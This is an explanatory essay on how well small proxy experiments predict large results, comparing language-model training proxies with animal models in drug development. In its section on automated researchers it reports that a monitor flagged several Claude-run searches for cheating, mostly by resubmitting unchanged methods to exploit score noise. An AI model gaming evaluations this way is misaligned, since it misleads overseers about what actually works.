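The expected maximum is about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean for 10 recipes, 2.51 for 100, 3.24 for 1,000 and 3.85 for 10,000. The winner should be 1.23 standard deviations better than the average recipe if ρ is 0.8 and 10 recipes are tested, and 1.25 better if ρ is 0.5 and 100 are tested. If each of the more predictive proxy runs takes ten times as much compute, the two plans use the same total compute and work about equally well.

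In small searches, this calculation favours testing more recipes, and does so more strongly than the drug calculations favour testing more drugs. At ρ of 0.5, going from 10 recipes to 100 raises the expected gain by 63%, while improving ρ to 0.6 raises it by 20%. Going from 1,000 recipes to 10,000 raises it by 19%, about as much as the improvement in ρ.

A developer can estimate ρ from decision accuracy. For two recipes chosen at random, the difference in proxy score and the difference in outcome also follow a bivariate normal distribution with correlation ρ. The chance that both differences have the same sign is

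decision accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The formula gives 50% when ρ is 0 and 100% when ρ is 1. The 80% decision accuracy in *DataDecide* corresponds to a ρ of about 0.81.

That figure describes a whole field of options, including poor ones. Suppose a developer uses proxy runs to eliminate most of the field, and the proxy scores of the finalists have only 0.3 times the original spread. This is roughly what remains after keeping the top 1% of a normal distribution. The variation that the proxy can't predict is as large as before. If k is the share of the spread that remains, the correlation among the finalists is

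ρ′ = kρ / √(k²ρ² + 1 − ρ²)

When k is 0.3 and ρ is 0.81, the correlation falls to about 0.38 and decision accuracy to about 62%. The proxy runs are as accurate as before, but the finalists' scores are so close that errors often reverse their order.

The fall may be smaller if the finalists are close variants of one recipe. If small-model results overstate one variant's performance, they may overstate the others' by a similar amount, and the errors then partly cancel when the variants are compared.

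These calculations all assume normal distributions. Scannell and Bosley also tried other distributions for the drug calculations, and report results that were sometimes identical, often similar and sometimes different in predictable ways. The assumption matters most for extreme scores, and a large search picks its winner from those. If a few recipes in a thousand get very high proxy scores because of a bug, or a trick that only works in small models, the top scorer will probably be one of them.

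Test quality also matters less when good options are common. Scannell, Bosley and colleagues intend their results for cases where fewer than about 10% of candidates are good. That suits early drug discovery, but a developer may only want a change that improves on the current recipe, and perhaps half of the sensible proposals would do so. In that case, if the developer accepts the top tenth of proposals by proxy score, 84% of the accepted changes will be real improvements at ρ of 0.5 and 90% at ρ of 0.6, so the worse proxy is often good enough.

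### Automated researchers running small experiments

Language models can now do much of this work as automated researchers. Each one proposes a change to a training method, has it tried on a small model, reads the score and decides what to try next. A laboratory that runs many of them can test far more ideas, but whether the changes that score best also work in large models still depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones.

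*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models choose experiments. Its eight tasks included selecting pretraining data and training small language models. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a second model, the same in every attempt, wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one H100 GPU for up to 40 hours. At least two human experts tried each task under the same limits. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

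Doing more experiments did not necessarily help. When Jaffe and Sherburn had an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, both design and code the experiments, it completed roughly three times as many training runs within the same limits. But its efficiency was statistically indistinguishable from when it worked with a separate coder, and it was slightly more likely to act on random variation in the scores. The best human experts guarded against this by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignoring any single improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1, by contrast, rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed.

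The models also relied on a good measure of progress. In most of the experiments, they could see a validation score calculated on data of the same kind as the final test. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the validation data and the scoring method, so the models had to devise their own measure. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell to 49% of its earlier value and Claude Opus 4.5's fell to 40%, although with only four tasks neither fall was statistically significant.

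The final test in *TasteVal* uses new data but the same task at the same scale. The 2.3 therefore measures how efficiently a model searches when it has a reliable score, not whether its solutions would work in a much larger model. Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that one GPU is far below the scale of leading AI development. When they use their results in forecasts of AI progress, they assume the difference in scale doesn't affect how quickly models improve at choosing experiments.

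Automated researchers could also predict better if they were good at judging ideas before testing them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models shown pairs of AI safety research proposals preferred the same one as experienced researchers. Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. By the arcsine formula, those figures correspond to correlations of about 0.31 and 0.75. Picking the favourite of 100 proposals at the lower correlation would give an expected gain of 0.77 standard deviations, the same as picking the favourite of four at the higher one. But this gain is in researchers' opinion of the proposal, which may differ from how well the project would turn out. The 92 pairs also came from judgements the researchers felt strongly about, so they may be easier than a typical choice.

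Two projects at Anthropic tried their winning methods on larger models. The earlier one, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the problem of training a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one 4 billion. Success was measured as the share of the performance gap recovered, where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if trained on correct labels. The copies of Claude reached 0.97 in five days, while two of the human researchers reached 0.23 after spending seven days tuning existing methods.

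Wen and colleagues then moved one of the top methods, which had scored 0.78, to Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system. The best version improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. The method corrects the weak model's labels using the strong model's own preferences between two answers, and in the new setting those preferences were too faint to be useful. Wen and colleagues suspect that they measured the preferences badly and that the method may still work. They also observe that the automated researchers' ideas tend to exploit features of the models and datasets on which they were found.

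This points to a limitation of the formula for the best of N recipes, which treats ρ as fixed however many recipes the developer tries. An automated researcher uses each score to adjust its next attempt and get a higher one. Over hundreds of attempts, it may drift toward methods that suit the small experiment especially well, which would lower the correlation with results elsewhere.

The second project had better results on larger models. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used Claude Opus 4.8 to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users when they are wrong). The models it trained had about 2 to 7 billion parameters, and each method had around 30 minutes on one GPU. Claude proposed 1,601 methods in total, typically 150 to 220 per behaviour.

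Chen and colleagues selected a leading method for each behaviour and tried it on a model 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, in some cases from a different family. All ten methods still improved on the untreated model. One reason may be that the search tested each method on three to five benchmarks together and gave an overall score of zero to any method that failed to improve all of them. When the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

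The evidence is encouraging but limited. A 4.7-fold increase in size is much smaller than the gap between most proxy runs and their targets. Beating an untreated model is also fairly easy, so many methods may be able to do it. Chen and colleagues retested only selected methods, so their results can't show whether the small models had ranked all the methods correctly, which is what ρ describes. They had also chosen which leading method to try using the same benchmark as in the main retest. But almost every behaviour also improved in a separate set of simulated conversations that played no part in that choice.

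Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the winning scores on the small models are biased upward, since each is the best of roughly 150 noisy results. A monitoring system flagged 39 methods for cheating, and in 26 of these cases the automated researcher had tried to exploit the noise by resubmitting an unchanged method. Resubmitting increases the number of attempts without adding new candidates.

For some changes, automated researchers can experiment directly on the large model instead of a proxy. Chen and colleagues ran two teams of 12 for a week each on models of 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, and both teams reduced the ten bad behaviours together. They also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap between the early version's safety score and a perfect one.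 The released version of Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. The 65% may somewhat overstate the improvement, because Sonnet 5 had been optimising the same kind of score.

These direct searches were practical because each attempt added only a short period of training to an existing model. The winning solution for Opus 4.8 used only about 2,400 examples. Testing changes to the pretraining recipe this way would require a new target run for every attempt, so developers still have to choose most of those changes with proxy runs.

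## Species differences and effects that change with model size

An early test can mislead even when researchers run it perfectly. A drug may work in rats and fail in people because the two species differ in something the drug depends on. The rat experiment then has internal validity but not external validity. Repeating it in more rats would only confirm a result that doesn't hold for people.

A drug binds to a target, usually a protein, then the cells that carry the target respond, and other cells and organs react to that response. Evolution may have altered any of these steps since the ancestors of rodents and primates separated about 85 million years ago. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga (2018), in *Is it possible to overcome issues of external validity in preclinical animal research?*, warn that a molecular pathway can look identical in two species and still behave very differently because of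 particular receptors or enzymes. A drug does nothing if the cells that matter lack its target, and it can do the reverse of what researchers expect if the target is on cells with the opposite function.

### TGN1412

The company TeGenero developed the antibody TGN1412 to treat a cancer of the immune system and autoimmune diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis. It binds to CD28, a receptor on T cells, which are a type of white blood cell. A T cell normally needs two signals from another cell to become active. The first is a fragment of, for example, a microbe, which the other cell presents to it. The second comes from a molecule on that other cell that binds to CD28. Most antibodies against CD28 attach near the top of the receptor, where its natural partners bind, and cannot activate a T cell by themselves. TGN1412 attaches to a different part, the C″D loop, and can activate T cells without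 the first signal (Attarwala, 2010, *TGN1412*).

Activating T cells might help treat an autoimmune disease, in which the immune system attacks the body, because some T cells, called regulatory T cells, restrain the others. According to *Translational Rodent Models for Research on Parasitic Protozoa*, mouse studies led researchers to expect that the antibody would mainly produce regulatory T cells and so calm the immune system.

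TGN1412 itself binds poorly to rodent CD28, so TeGenero tested its safety in rhesus and cynomolgus macaques, whose CD28 it binds well. The monkeys tolerated weekly doses of 50 mg per kilogram of body weight for four weeks. Their T cells multiplied as intended. Levels of some cytokines, the proteins that immune cells use to signal to one another, rose moderately, but no animal became ill. Tests on human white blood cells showed no sign of danger either. TeGenero chose a first human dose of 0.1 mg per kilogram, one five-hundredth of the dose the monkeys had tolerated.

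On 13 March 2006, six healthy young men in London received that dose at about the same time. They began to react within minutes. Their T cells released large amounts of cytokines, which caused severe inflammation and organ failure. The first man already had symptoms when staff gave the sixth his infusion. All six were in intensive care within 12 to 16 hours and all survived, according to *Cancer immunotherapy trials*. *Living in LALA land?*, a 2024 review of antibody design, reports that some suffered permanent injury.

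*Revisiting CD28 Superagonist TGN1412 as Potential Therapeutic for Pediatric B Cell Leukemia* recounts that people first suspected contamination or foul play, but the British medicines regulator quickly established that the drug was pure and correctly made. Some researchers later thought that CD28's C″D loop differed slightly between macaques and people, making the antibody bind less well in the monkeys. *Signaling Signatures and Functional Properties of Anti-Human CD28 Superagonistic Antibodies* tested this by sequencing CD28 from 25 monkeys. In all of them, the part outside the cell was identical to the human version, and the antibody bound to monkey and human T cells similarly. But in the monkey cells, it did not set off the calcium signal that accompanies activation.

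A better explanation is that macaques have the receptor, CD28, but not on the cells that release most of the cytokines in people. Those cells are effector memory T cells, which remain in the body after earlier infections and respond quickly to new ones. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* recounts that human effector memory cells of the relevant type keep CD28, while those of macaques lose it as they mature. Laboratory mice were no better a guide, because they live in such clean conditions that they don't develop these cells at all.

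This also explains why a 500-fold safety margin gave no protection. A margin allows for people being more sensitive than monkeys to the same effect, but not for an effect that the monkeys can't have. The missing receptor may not be the full explanation, though. *Living in LALA land?* points out that activation also depended on the stem of the antibody, its Fc region, and suggests that researchers underestimated the role of the receptors that bind to it.

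An apparent species difference can arise because the animal studies were too short. Fialuridine, a drug for hepatitis B, killed five patients through liver damage in a Phase II trial, although it had caused no such damage in several animal species at a hundred times the human dose. The first patient fell ill in week 13. Infected woodchucks later developed similar injuries from about week 12 of treatment, so a long enough study in them could have revealed the danger. Attarwala attributes the failure to the lack of long studies before the trial.

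### Human cells outside a human body

The tests of TGN1412 on human white blood cells used the right species but still missed the danger. Stebbings and colleagues (2007), at the British institute that sets standards for biological medicines, later worked out why. Human blood cells released few cytokines when the antibody floated freely in the culture fluid, but they responded strongly when the researchers fixed it to a plastic surface or added cells from the lining of blood vessels. In the body, an antibody meets T cells packed among other tissues, and a suspension of blood cells in a dish doesn't reproduce those conditions.

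Most cell tests leave out much more. A standard culture contains one type of cell in a flat layer under still fluid, with no blood flow, no immune system and no liver to break the drug down. Cell lines divide indefinitely, which gives researchers an unlimited supply, but they often come from tumours and can lose functions of the original tissue. HepG2, a widely used liver line, makes only small amounts of many enzymes that process drugs in a healthy liver. If a compound becomes poisonous only after those enzymes alter it, HepG2 cells may survive a dose that would damage a patient.

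Organs-on-chips restore some of these features by growing several types of human cell together in a small device while fluid flows past them. Soheili, Gilzad Kohan and colleagues (2026), in *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling for pharmaceutical development*, describe an early lung chip that stretched its cells rhythmically, as breathing does. The stretching made toxic and inflammatory reactions stronger, so a still culture would have understated them. They also report a blinded test in which a liver chip identified 87% of the drugs that damage the liver and flagged none of the harmless ones. That result is impressive, but the test included only 27 compounds, and a chip with one organ can't show drug effects that depend on another organ.

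This is less of a problem for proxy runs. A small language model normally has every kind of component the large one has and goes through the same sort of training, so it is more like a small animal than a dish of cells.

### The same mouse data, two opposite conclusions

TGN1412 is a single case, but researchers have also tried to measure more generally how closely mice resemble people. The best-known attempt concerned severe inflammation, where nearly 150 clinical trials of drugs to block the inflammatory response in critically ill patients had failed.

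Seok, Warren and colleagues (2013), in *Genomic responses in mouse models poorly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, compared how gene activity in white blood cells changes in humans and mice after an injury. The human samples came from 167 trauma patients, 244 burn patients and four healthy volunteers given a small dose of bacterial toxin. Each of the three conditions had a mouse model with 16 treated animals and 16 controls. The researchers selected the 4,918 genes whose activity at least doubled or halved in one or more of the human conditions and whose matching mouse gene they had measured. Then they compared the largest change in each gene's activity across the six datasets.

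Trauma and burns produced almost the same response in humans, with a squared correlation (R²) of 0.91 and 97% of the genes changing in the same direction. R² between any human condition and any mouse model was at most 0.09, and 47% to 63% of genes changed in the same direction, compared with 50% expected by chance. The mouse models didn't resemble one another much either.

Two years later, Takao and Miyakawa (2015), in *Genomic responses in mouse models greatly mimic human inflammatory diseases*, reanalysed the same data and reached the opposite conclusion. They restricted the comparison to genes that had changed significantly in both species. The rank correlations between mice and people rose to between 0.43 and 0.68, and 77% to 93% of the genes changed in the same direction. They said the earlier team had used "inappropriately biased methodologies" (quoted in *Pick one*, a 2014 blog post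 on the dispute).

The choice of genes can account for most of the disagreement. Suppose, in an invented example, that 1,000 genes respond in patients but only 200 of them respond in mice, and that 90% of those 200 change in the same direction as in people. The other 800 barely change in mice, so their apparent rise or fall is mostly measurement noise, and about half will match by chance. The same mice would then show a 58% match across all 1,000 genes (180 + 400 = 580) and a 90% match across the 200 that respond in both species.

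The two papers also report different statistics, which makes the gap look wider. An R² of 0.09 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of 0.3, so the fairest rough comparison is between correlations of at most 0.3 in one paper and 0.43 to 0.68 in the other.

Takao and Miyakawa's result is good evidence that mice and people share part of the inflammatory response, because their filter alone cannot account for all the agreement they found. If the two species responded independently, and genes were equally likely to rise or fall, a gene that changed in both would change in the same direction only half the time. But a drug developer cannot apply the filter before a trial, because it requires knowing which genes respond in patients. The developer sees a gene change in mice and wants to know whether it will change in people. Seok and colleagues also started from the genes that responded in mice,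 and R² for the mouse comparisons still reached only 0.22.

Weidner, Steinfath and colleagues (2016), in *Defining the optimal animal model for translational research using gene set enrichment analysis*, objected to both ways of selecting genes. When they applied Takao and Miyakawa's filter to more of the datasets, 121 of 137 comparisons showed a significant correlation, so the filter can't help a researcher choose between models. They instead used all the measured genes, with no threshold, to identify which inflammatory pathways, or groups of genes that work together, were more or less active.

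By this measure, 57% of the human–mouse comparisons showed significant agreement, compared with 96% of the human–human ones. Agreement with the human data depended heavily on the mouse model. Mice infected with *Staphylococcus aureus*, or with a bowel punctured so that bacteria leaked out, matched most human datasets about as well as the human datasets matched each other. Mice given a bacterial toxin by mouth, or pneumonia bacteria through the windpipe, showed no correlation with the human conditions.

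None of the three analyses tested a treatment, so even the best-matching mouse model might not correctly predict how a drug affects patients. Weidner and colleagues could identify the good models only by comparing them with data from patients.

Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga call this problem the extrapolator's circle. To know whether a mechanism in mice is similar enough to the human one, researchers must already understand the human one, and by then they may not need the mice. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga conclude that no improvement in animal research can overcome species differences, and they want money to go to methods based on human cells instead. The problem is real, but partial knowledge of the human system can be enough to rule out a bad animal model, even if it may not be enough to show that a model is good. Before 2006, researchers could have learned from blood samples that human effector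 memory cells carry CD28 and macaque ones don't, without knowing what TGN1412 would do.

### When a larger model reverses the result

The counterpart in model training would be a change to the recipe that really does help a small model and harm a large one. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) reports a clear example.

They asked how many times a model should reread a scarce source of text. In each experiment the scarce source was 100 million tokens long and supplied 80% of the training text, while ordinary web text supplied the rest. Going through the source *r* times therefore meant training on 125 million × *r* tokens in total. They trained a separate model from start to finish for every count, and measured its loss on text from the same source that it had not seen. With text derived from Wikipedia, part of the results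 looked like this:

| Passes over the source | Loss at 35 million parameters | Loss at 80 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.229 | 2.977 |
| 24 | 3.005 | 2.905 |
| 36 | 2.941 | 3.044 |

The smaller model did better with 36 passes than with 24, and the larger one did better with 24. Each result is an average of three or four runs. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.01 at both counts, so the reversal can't be due to luck.

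More passes give the model more training, which lowers the loss, but they also repeat the same text, which can raise its loss on new text. A likely reason for the reversal is that larger models memorise repeated text more readily, so the harm outweighs the benefit after fewer passes. Wang and Kanamori's experiments fit that explanation but do not establish it.

They also derived the exact condition for a reversal. Let *m* be the advantage of 36 passes over 24 in the small model, and let δ(*r*) be the change in loss for a given count when the model grows. The improvement from choosing 24 instead of 36 at the larger size is

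G = δ(36) − δ(24) − m

Here *m* is 3.005 − 2.941 = 0.064. Growth raised the loss by 0.103 with 36 passes and lowered it by 0.100 with 24, so G is 0.103 + 0.100 − 0.064 = 0.139. The order reverses whenever the sum of the first two terms exceeds *m*.

More proxy runs at the small size would measure *m* more precisely but leave both values of δ unknown. A developer could train a thousand models of 35 million parameters, establish beyond doubt that 36 passes are better at that size, and still choose wrongly for a model little more than twice as large. Similarly, testing TGN1412 in a thousand more macaques would not have helped predict its effects in humans.

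The reversals were larger at larger sizes. On Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text and code, 16 passes narrowly beat 8 at 50 million parameters. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes, which is half as much training, beat 16 by about half a unit of loss in all twelve pairs of runs.

Wang and Kanamori used the same learning rate at every model size. This is a weakness, because a learning rate that suits small models better than large ones can produce differences that look like an effect of size. The direction of the effect also depends on the rest of the design. Wang and Kanamori cite a concurrent study by Li and colleagues in which every model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, and larger models did best with slightly more repetition. The finding that larger models need less repetition therefore describes what happened when the scarce source stayed the same size while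 the model grew, and is not a general law.

Repetition can also change which data a developer should select. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) examines this in models that learn from captioned images. Strict filtering leaves a small set of high-quality examples, which works best for a short training run. In a longer run, the model sees those examples many times and learns less from each pass, until fresh examples of lower quality become more useful. A developer who chooses the strictest filter because it did best in short proxy runs may therefore choose the wrong one for the target run.

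Magnusson and colleagues found that small models ranked about 80% of pairs of text collections correctly, so these cases do not mean that proxy rankings usually reverse. The risk of a reversal is greatest when a change has a drawback that grows with model size or a benefit that disappears.

### Failures and abilities that appear only in large models

Some problems don't show up in proxy runs under normal settings. Chowdhery, Narang and colleagues reported in *PaLM* (2022) that the training loss of Google's 540-billion-parameter model jumped suddenly on about 20 occasions, while their smaller models showed no such jumps. After each jump, they restarted training from a version saved shortly before it and skipped some of the data.

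A proxy can still be useful if researchers deliberately make it susceptible to the problem they want to study. In *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023) raised the learning rate of small models until they developed two kinds of instability seen in large ones. Remedies already used in large models also worked in the small ones. Animal researchers do something similar when they look for a species susceptible to a disease.

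Small models, too, can lack abilities that larger ones have. Researchers call these abilities emergent. König and colleagues point out that researchers cannot study an emergent ability with proxies below the size at which it appears.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that many of these sudden jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose an arithmetic answer has five digits and the model gets each digit right with probability *p*. If a single wrong digit makes the whole answer wrong, the chance of a correct answer is *p*⁵. As *p* rises from 0.4 to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the score goes from 1% to 8%, 33% and 59%. The model improves gradually, but its score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit, several apparent jumps became smooth curves.

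The Olmo developers' score is based on the probability of the correct answer, so it avoids such jumps in the same way. But Schaeffer and colleagues' reply doesn't prove that every ability develops smoothly, and a user who needs all five digits to be right still sees the jump.

Larger models can also do worse than smaller ones, which researchers call inverse scaling. A public contest, the Inverse Scaling Prize, collected 11 such tasks, most of them built to expose a weakness. In one, the model has to finish a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models are more likely to give the version they have memorised.

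In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) looked for the effect in ordinary benchmarks by giving 1,485 problems to 31 models with between 0.5 billion and 405 billion parameters. On 115 of the problems (7.7%), models with up to 10 billion parameters did better than those with more than 70 billion, by an average of 28 percentage points. The larger models tended to write longer answers, and Hakim suspected that the extra elaboration introduced mistakes.

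To test this, Hakim gave seven of the models the 115 problems again and told them to answer briefly. The larger models' accuracy rose by 26 points and the smaller models' fell by 3, which cut the smaller models' lead from 44 points to 15. On school mathematics and science questions, the larger models moved ahead. On BoolQ, where the model must combine information from a passage, the gap hardly changed.

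The experiment shows that a prompt can create an apparent effect of size, but it probably overstates how much of the effect brevity explains. Hakim chose those 115 problems because the large models did badly on them. When a group is selected for low scores, almost any change in conditions tends to raise its scores. The small models, already at 84%, had more room to fall than to rise. The BoolQ result is some evidence against this explanation, since those problems were selected the same way and the gap did not shrink.

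Neither objection applies to the reversal that Wang and Kanamori found. They measured loss, which changes smoothly, and their models did not have to write answers or follow a prompt.

### A series of sizes between the proxy and the target

A developer who fears a reversal can train models at several intermediate sizes, an option that drug developers don't have. Each additional size shows how the effect changes as the model grows, which helps estimate the two values of δ that no amount of work at a single size can provide.

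No comparable series of steps leads from mouse to human. Species differ in thousands of ways at once, and a closer relative of humans isn't always a better predictor of human results. Macaques are much closer to people than woodchucks are, yet tests in macaques didn't reveal the danger of TGN1412, while woodchucks developed the liver damage that fialuridine caused in patients. Researchers can make a mouse more human in one respect. *TGN1412 Induces Lymphopenia and Human Cytokine Release in a Humanized Mouse Model* describes mice with human immune cells that responded to the antibody. But researchers can't breed animals that are 10%, 30% and 60% of the way to being human, plot a drug's effect in each and extend the line to 100%.

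Extrapolating from small training runs can predict a large model's loss well. König and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, accurately predicted the performance of its 67-billion-parameter model from proxy runs that used a thousand times less compute. They add that scaling laws often hold only while the mixture of training data stays the same, and that predictions are less dependable across different training recipes. This matters to a developer comparing two recipes, because the difference between them may be smaller than the error in either prediction.

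Wang and Kanamori tested extrapolation on the decision that had reversed. They trained models of 35, 50 and 80 million parameters on two new sources, medical papers from PubMed and American court decisions, with seven different numbers of passes. At each size, they measured how far each number's loss was above the lowest loss, and they extended the trend to 520 million parameters. They kept only the three most promising numbers before training the larger models.

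When they trained the larger models with all seven numbers, the best one for each source was among the three they had kept. Reusing the best number from the 80-million-parameter models would have raised the loss by 0.85 for the medical papers and 2.49 for the court decisions, many times the difference between 24 and 36 passes in the Wikipedia experiment. They estimated that running the small models and then testing only the three remaining numbers at the larger size would take about a third of the compute needed to test all seven at that size.

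Predicting the single best number of passes was harder. At 200 million parameters, their fitted curve correctly predicted the best of the seven numbers of passes for the court decisions, and its prediction for the medical papers came within 0.04 of the lowest loss. On Proof-Pile-2, they fitted the curve to models of 35 and 50 million parameters and extended it about tenfold to 520 million. It predicted that 4 passes would be best, but 8 were better. A developer who can afford three large runs could have corrected that mistake by also trying 8, but one who can afford only a single target run would have had to train with 4.

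## Artificially induced diseases and artificially induced model behaviour

Even if rats and people had identical biology, testing a stroke drug in rats could still give misleading results. The rats are young and healthy, and a researcher causes the stroke at a known moment. Most patients are old, already have other illnesses, and reach hospital hours after the stroke began. The experiment therefore tests the drug on a different condition from the one doctors treat.

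Researchers can make a similar mistake with language models. Some properties normally arise during a long, expensive training run. To study them cheaply, researchers often induce them by training a finished model a little further, and the induced property may differ from the one they wanted to study.

### Strokes in the laboratory and in the hospital

Van der Worp and colleagues compared the animals used in stroke research with human patients. Over 95% of the studies used rats or mice, which were almost always young. About 10% used animals with high blood pressure, and fewer than 1% used animals with diabetes. Up to 75% of patients with acute stroke have high blood pressure, and up to 68% have high blood sugar.

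Treatment timing differs even more. In tests of five neuroprotective drugs that had also reached human trials, animals received treatment a median of 10 minutes after the stroke began. Hospitals can't treat patients that quickly, and by the time they can, little tissue may be left to save.

For example, *Quest for Quality in Translational Stroke Research*, a 2022 review, reports that the stroke drug tirilazad reduced infarcts by 29% on average in 18 studies of 544 animals. Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga point out that it worked in animals when given within 10 minutes of the stroke, while patients received it within five hours. A review of all the human trials found that tirilazad made outcomes worse. Late treatment could easily explain a lack of benefit, but it explains harm less well.

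Pound and Ritskes-Hoitinga note that some researchers call such mismatches failures of construct validity. Unlike species differences, these mismatches can in principle be fixed. Researchers could use older animals with other illnesses and treat them later, although this would make the animals suffer for longer.

In some other diseases, the way researchers induce the illness can distort the result. In animal experiments on multiple sclerosis, they usually give the drug some days before symptoms appear. The drug may then work by preventing the induction, which doesn't help patients, because doctors can't identify them before they fall ill.

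The standard mouse for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, carries 23 copies of a mutated human gene. Only about 3% of patients have mutations in that gene. Van der Worp and colleagues suggest that the mice may be so ill that only a drug that directly blocked the gene's protein could help them. The mice may also be prone to infections, which would explain why several of the drugs that seemed to work were antibiotics or general anti-inflammatories. An artificially induced disease can therefore make a useful drug seem ineffective or a useless one seem effective.

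### NXY-059 and the SAINT trials

NXY-059 was designed to trap free radicals, reactive molecules that damage brain cells after a stroke. Its animal evidence was unusually broad. *Evidence for the Efficacy of NXY-059 in Experimental Focal Cerebral Ischaemia* (Macleod, van der Worp and colleagues, 2008) reviewed 11 publications on mice, rats, rabbits and marmosets. Nine of these measured infarct volume, the volume of brain tissue killed by the stroke, in a total of 408 animals. NXY-059 reduced it by an average of 43.3% (95% confidence interval 34.7% to 52.8%). Together, the publications met all the criteria that a group of stroke researchers from universities and industry had set for such evidence, including success in two laboratories, in primates, and with both temporary and permanent blockages.

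AstraZeneca then sponsored two large randomised trials, SAINT I and SAINT II. Patients received a 72-hour infusion of the drug or a placebo, starting within six hours of their first symptoms. After 90 days, doctors rated their disability on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 5 (bedridden). An odds ratio above 1 means patients given the drug had better odds of a less disabling outcome.

| | Patients randomised | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
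|---|---|---|---|
| SAINT I | 1,722 | 1.20 | 1.01 to 1.42 |
| SAINT II | 3,306 | 0.94 | 0.83 to 1.06 |
| Both trials | 5,028 | 1.02 | 0.92 to 1.13 |

In the SAINT I trial, the drug NXY-059 produced a barely statistically significant improvement in disability but did not improve neurological function (Lees, Zivin and colleagues, *NXY-059 for acute ischemic stroke*, 2006). The larger SAINT II trial found no benefit on any measure (Shuaib, Lees and colleagues, *NXY-059 for the treatment of acute ischemic stroke*, 2007). A pooled analysis of the two trials concluded that the drug was ineffective and that the first result was probably due to chance (Diener, Lees and colleagues, *NXY-059 for the Treatment of Acute Stroke*, 2008).

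The animals and the patients differed in ways that could have mattered. Only 7% of the animals had high blood pressure, compared with 77% of the patients in SAINT II. Macleod and colleagues found that the drug reduced infarcts by 47.8% in healthy animals but by only 17.6% in rats with high blood pressure. If people responded in the same way, the expected reduction in a group like the SAINT II patients would be

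0.77 × 17.6% + 0.23 × 47.8% ≈ 25%

By this rough calculation, blood pressure could explain much of the gap between animals and patients, but some benefit should have remained. The two figures also come from different experiments, so something other than blood pressure may have caused part of the difference.

Patients were also treated later than the animals. In SAINT II, treatment began a mean of 228 minutes after the first symptoms, compared with a median of 145 minutes in the animals. It is unclear whether this delay was too long. *The Biochemical Basis of Hydroxymethylglutaryl-CoA Reductase Inhibitors as Neuroprotective Agents*, a 2010 review mainly about statins, reports that NXY-059 still protected rats four or five hours after the blockage. But it no longer helped rabbits with strokes caused by small blood clots when treatment began after three hours. Macleod and colleagues could not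 include those rabbit results in their 43.3% average because the outcome measure did not fit the calculation.

The animal results could also have been right and the human trials wrong. Macleod and colleagues acknowledge that the trials may have missed a real benefit by chance, or because they tested the drug in the wrong patients or at the wrong time. Diener and colleagues add that doctors may have rated disability inconsistently, and that differences in rehabilitation may have hidden an effect. Some patients may also have had no brain tissue left to save.

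The trial data weaken this explanation but do not rule it out. The pooled confidence interval is compatible with at most a small average benefit. Among patients whose blood levels of the drug were measured, 96% had levels well above those that protected animals. The drug also did no better in patients treated within four hours than in those treated later. But two-thirds of the earlier group started treatment between three and four hours, and only 105 patients in the two trials started within two. The trials therefore provide little evidence about very early treatment.

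A third possibility is that NXY-059 never protected the brain, even in animals. *Neuroprotection in Acute Ischemic Stroke*, a 2022 review, reports that Antonic and colleagues tested the drug again after the trials and found that it did not work. Macleod and colleagues' main conclusion was that weak study design had exaggerated the original animal results.

The SAINT trials can't separate these explanations, because the patients differed from the animals in age, health, treatment timing and species all at once. *Brain cytoprotection in acute ischemic stroke in the reperfusion era*, a 2026 review, concludes only that this drug failed at this dose, with this timing and in these patients. Experiments that changed one condition at a time, such as the animals' age or the delay before treatment, would show how much each contributes.

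### Fine-tuning as a stand-in for pretraining

König and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in research on privacy. A language model can memorise some of its training text. An attacker may then be able to extract a private detail from the model or work out whether a particular document was in the training data. Measuring this leakage directly would require pretraining a model with and without a set of private documents, which is too expensive. Many researchers instead fine-tune a finished model on the documents for several passes.

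König and colleagues call this a proxy treatment, and it can mislead even when the model is full-sized. In single-pass pretraining, the model sees each document once and typically forgets the early ones as it trains on a vast amount of other text. In the fine-tuning experiment, it sees the documents repeatedly, which increases leakage, and has little or no later training to make it forget them.

Fine-tuning experiments therefore tend to overestimate how much a pretrained model leaks. Developers who rely on them may accept worse performance in return for protection they don't need.

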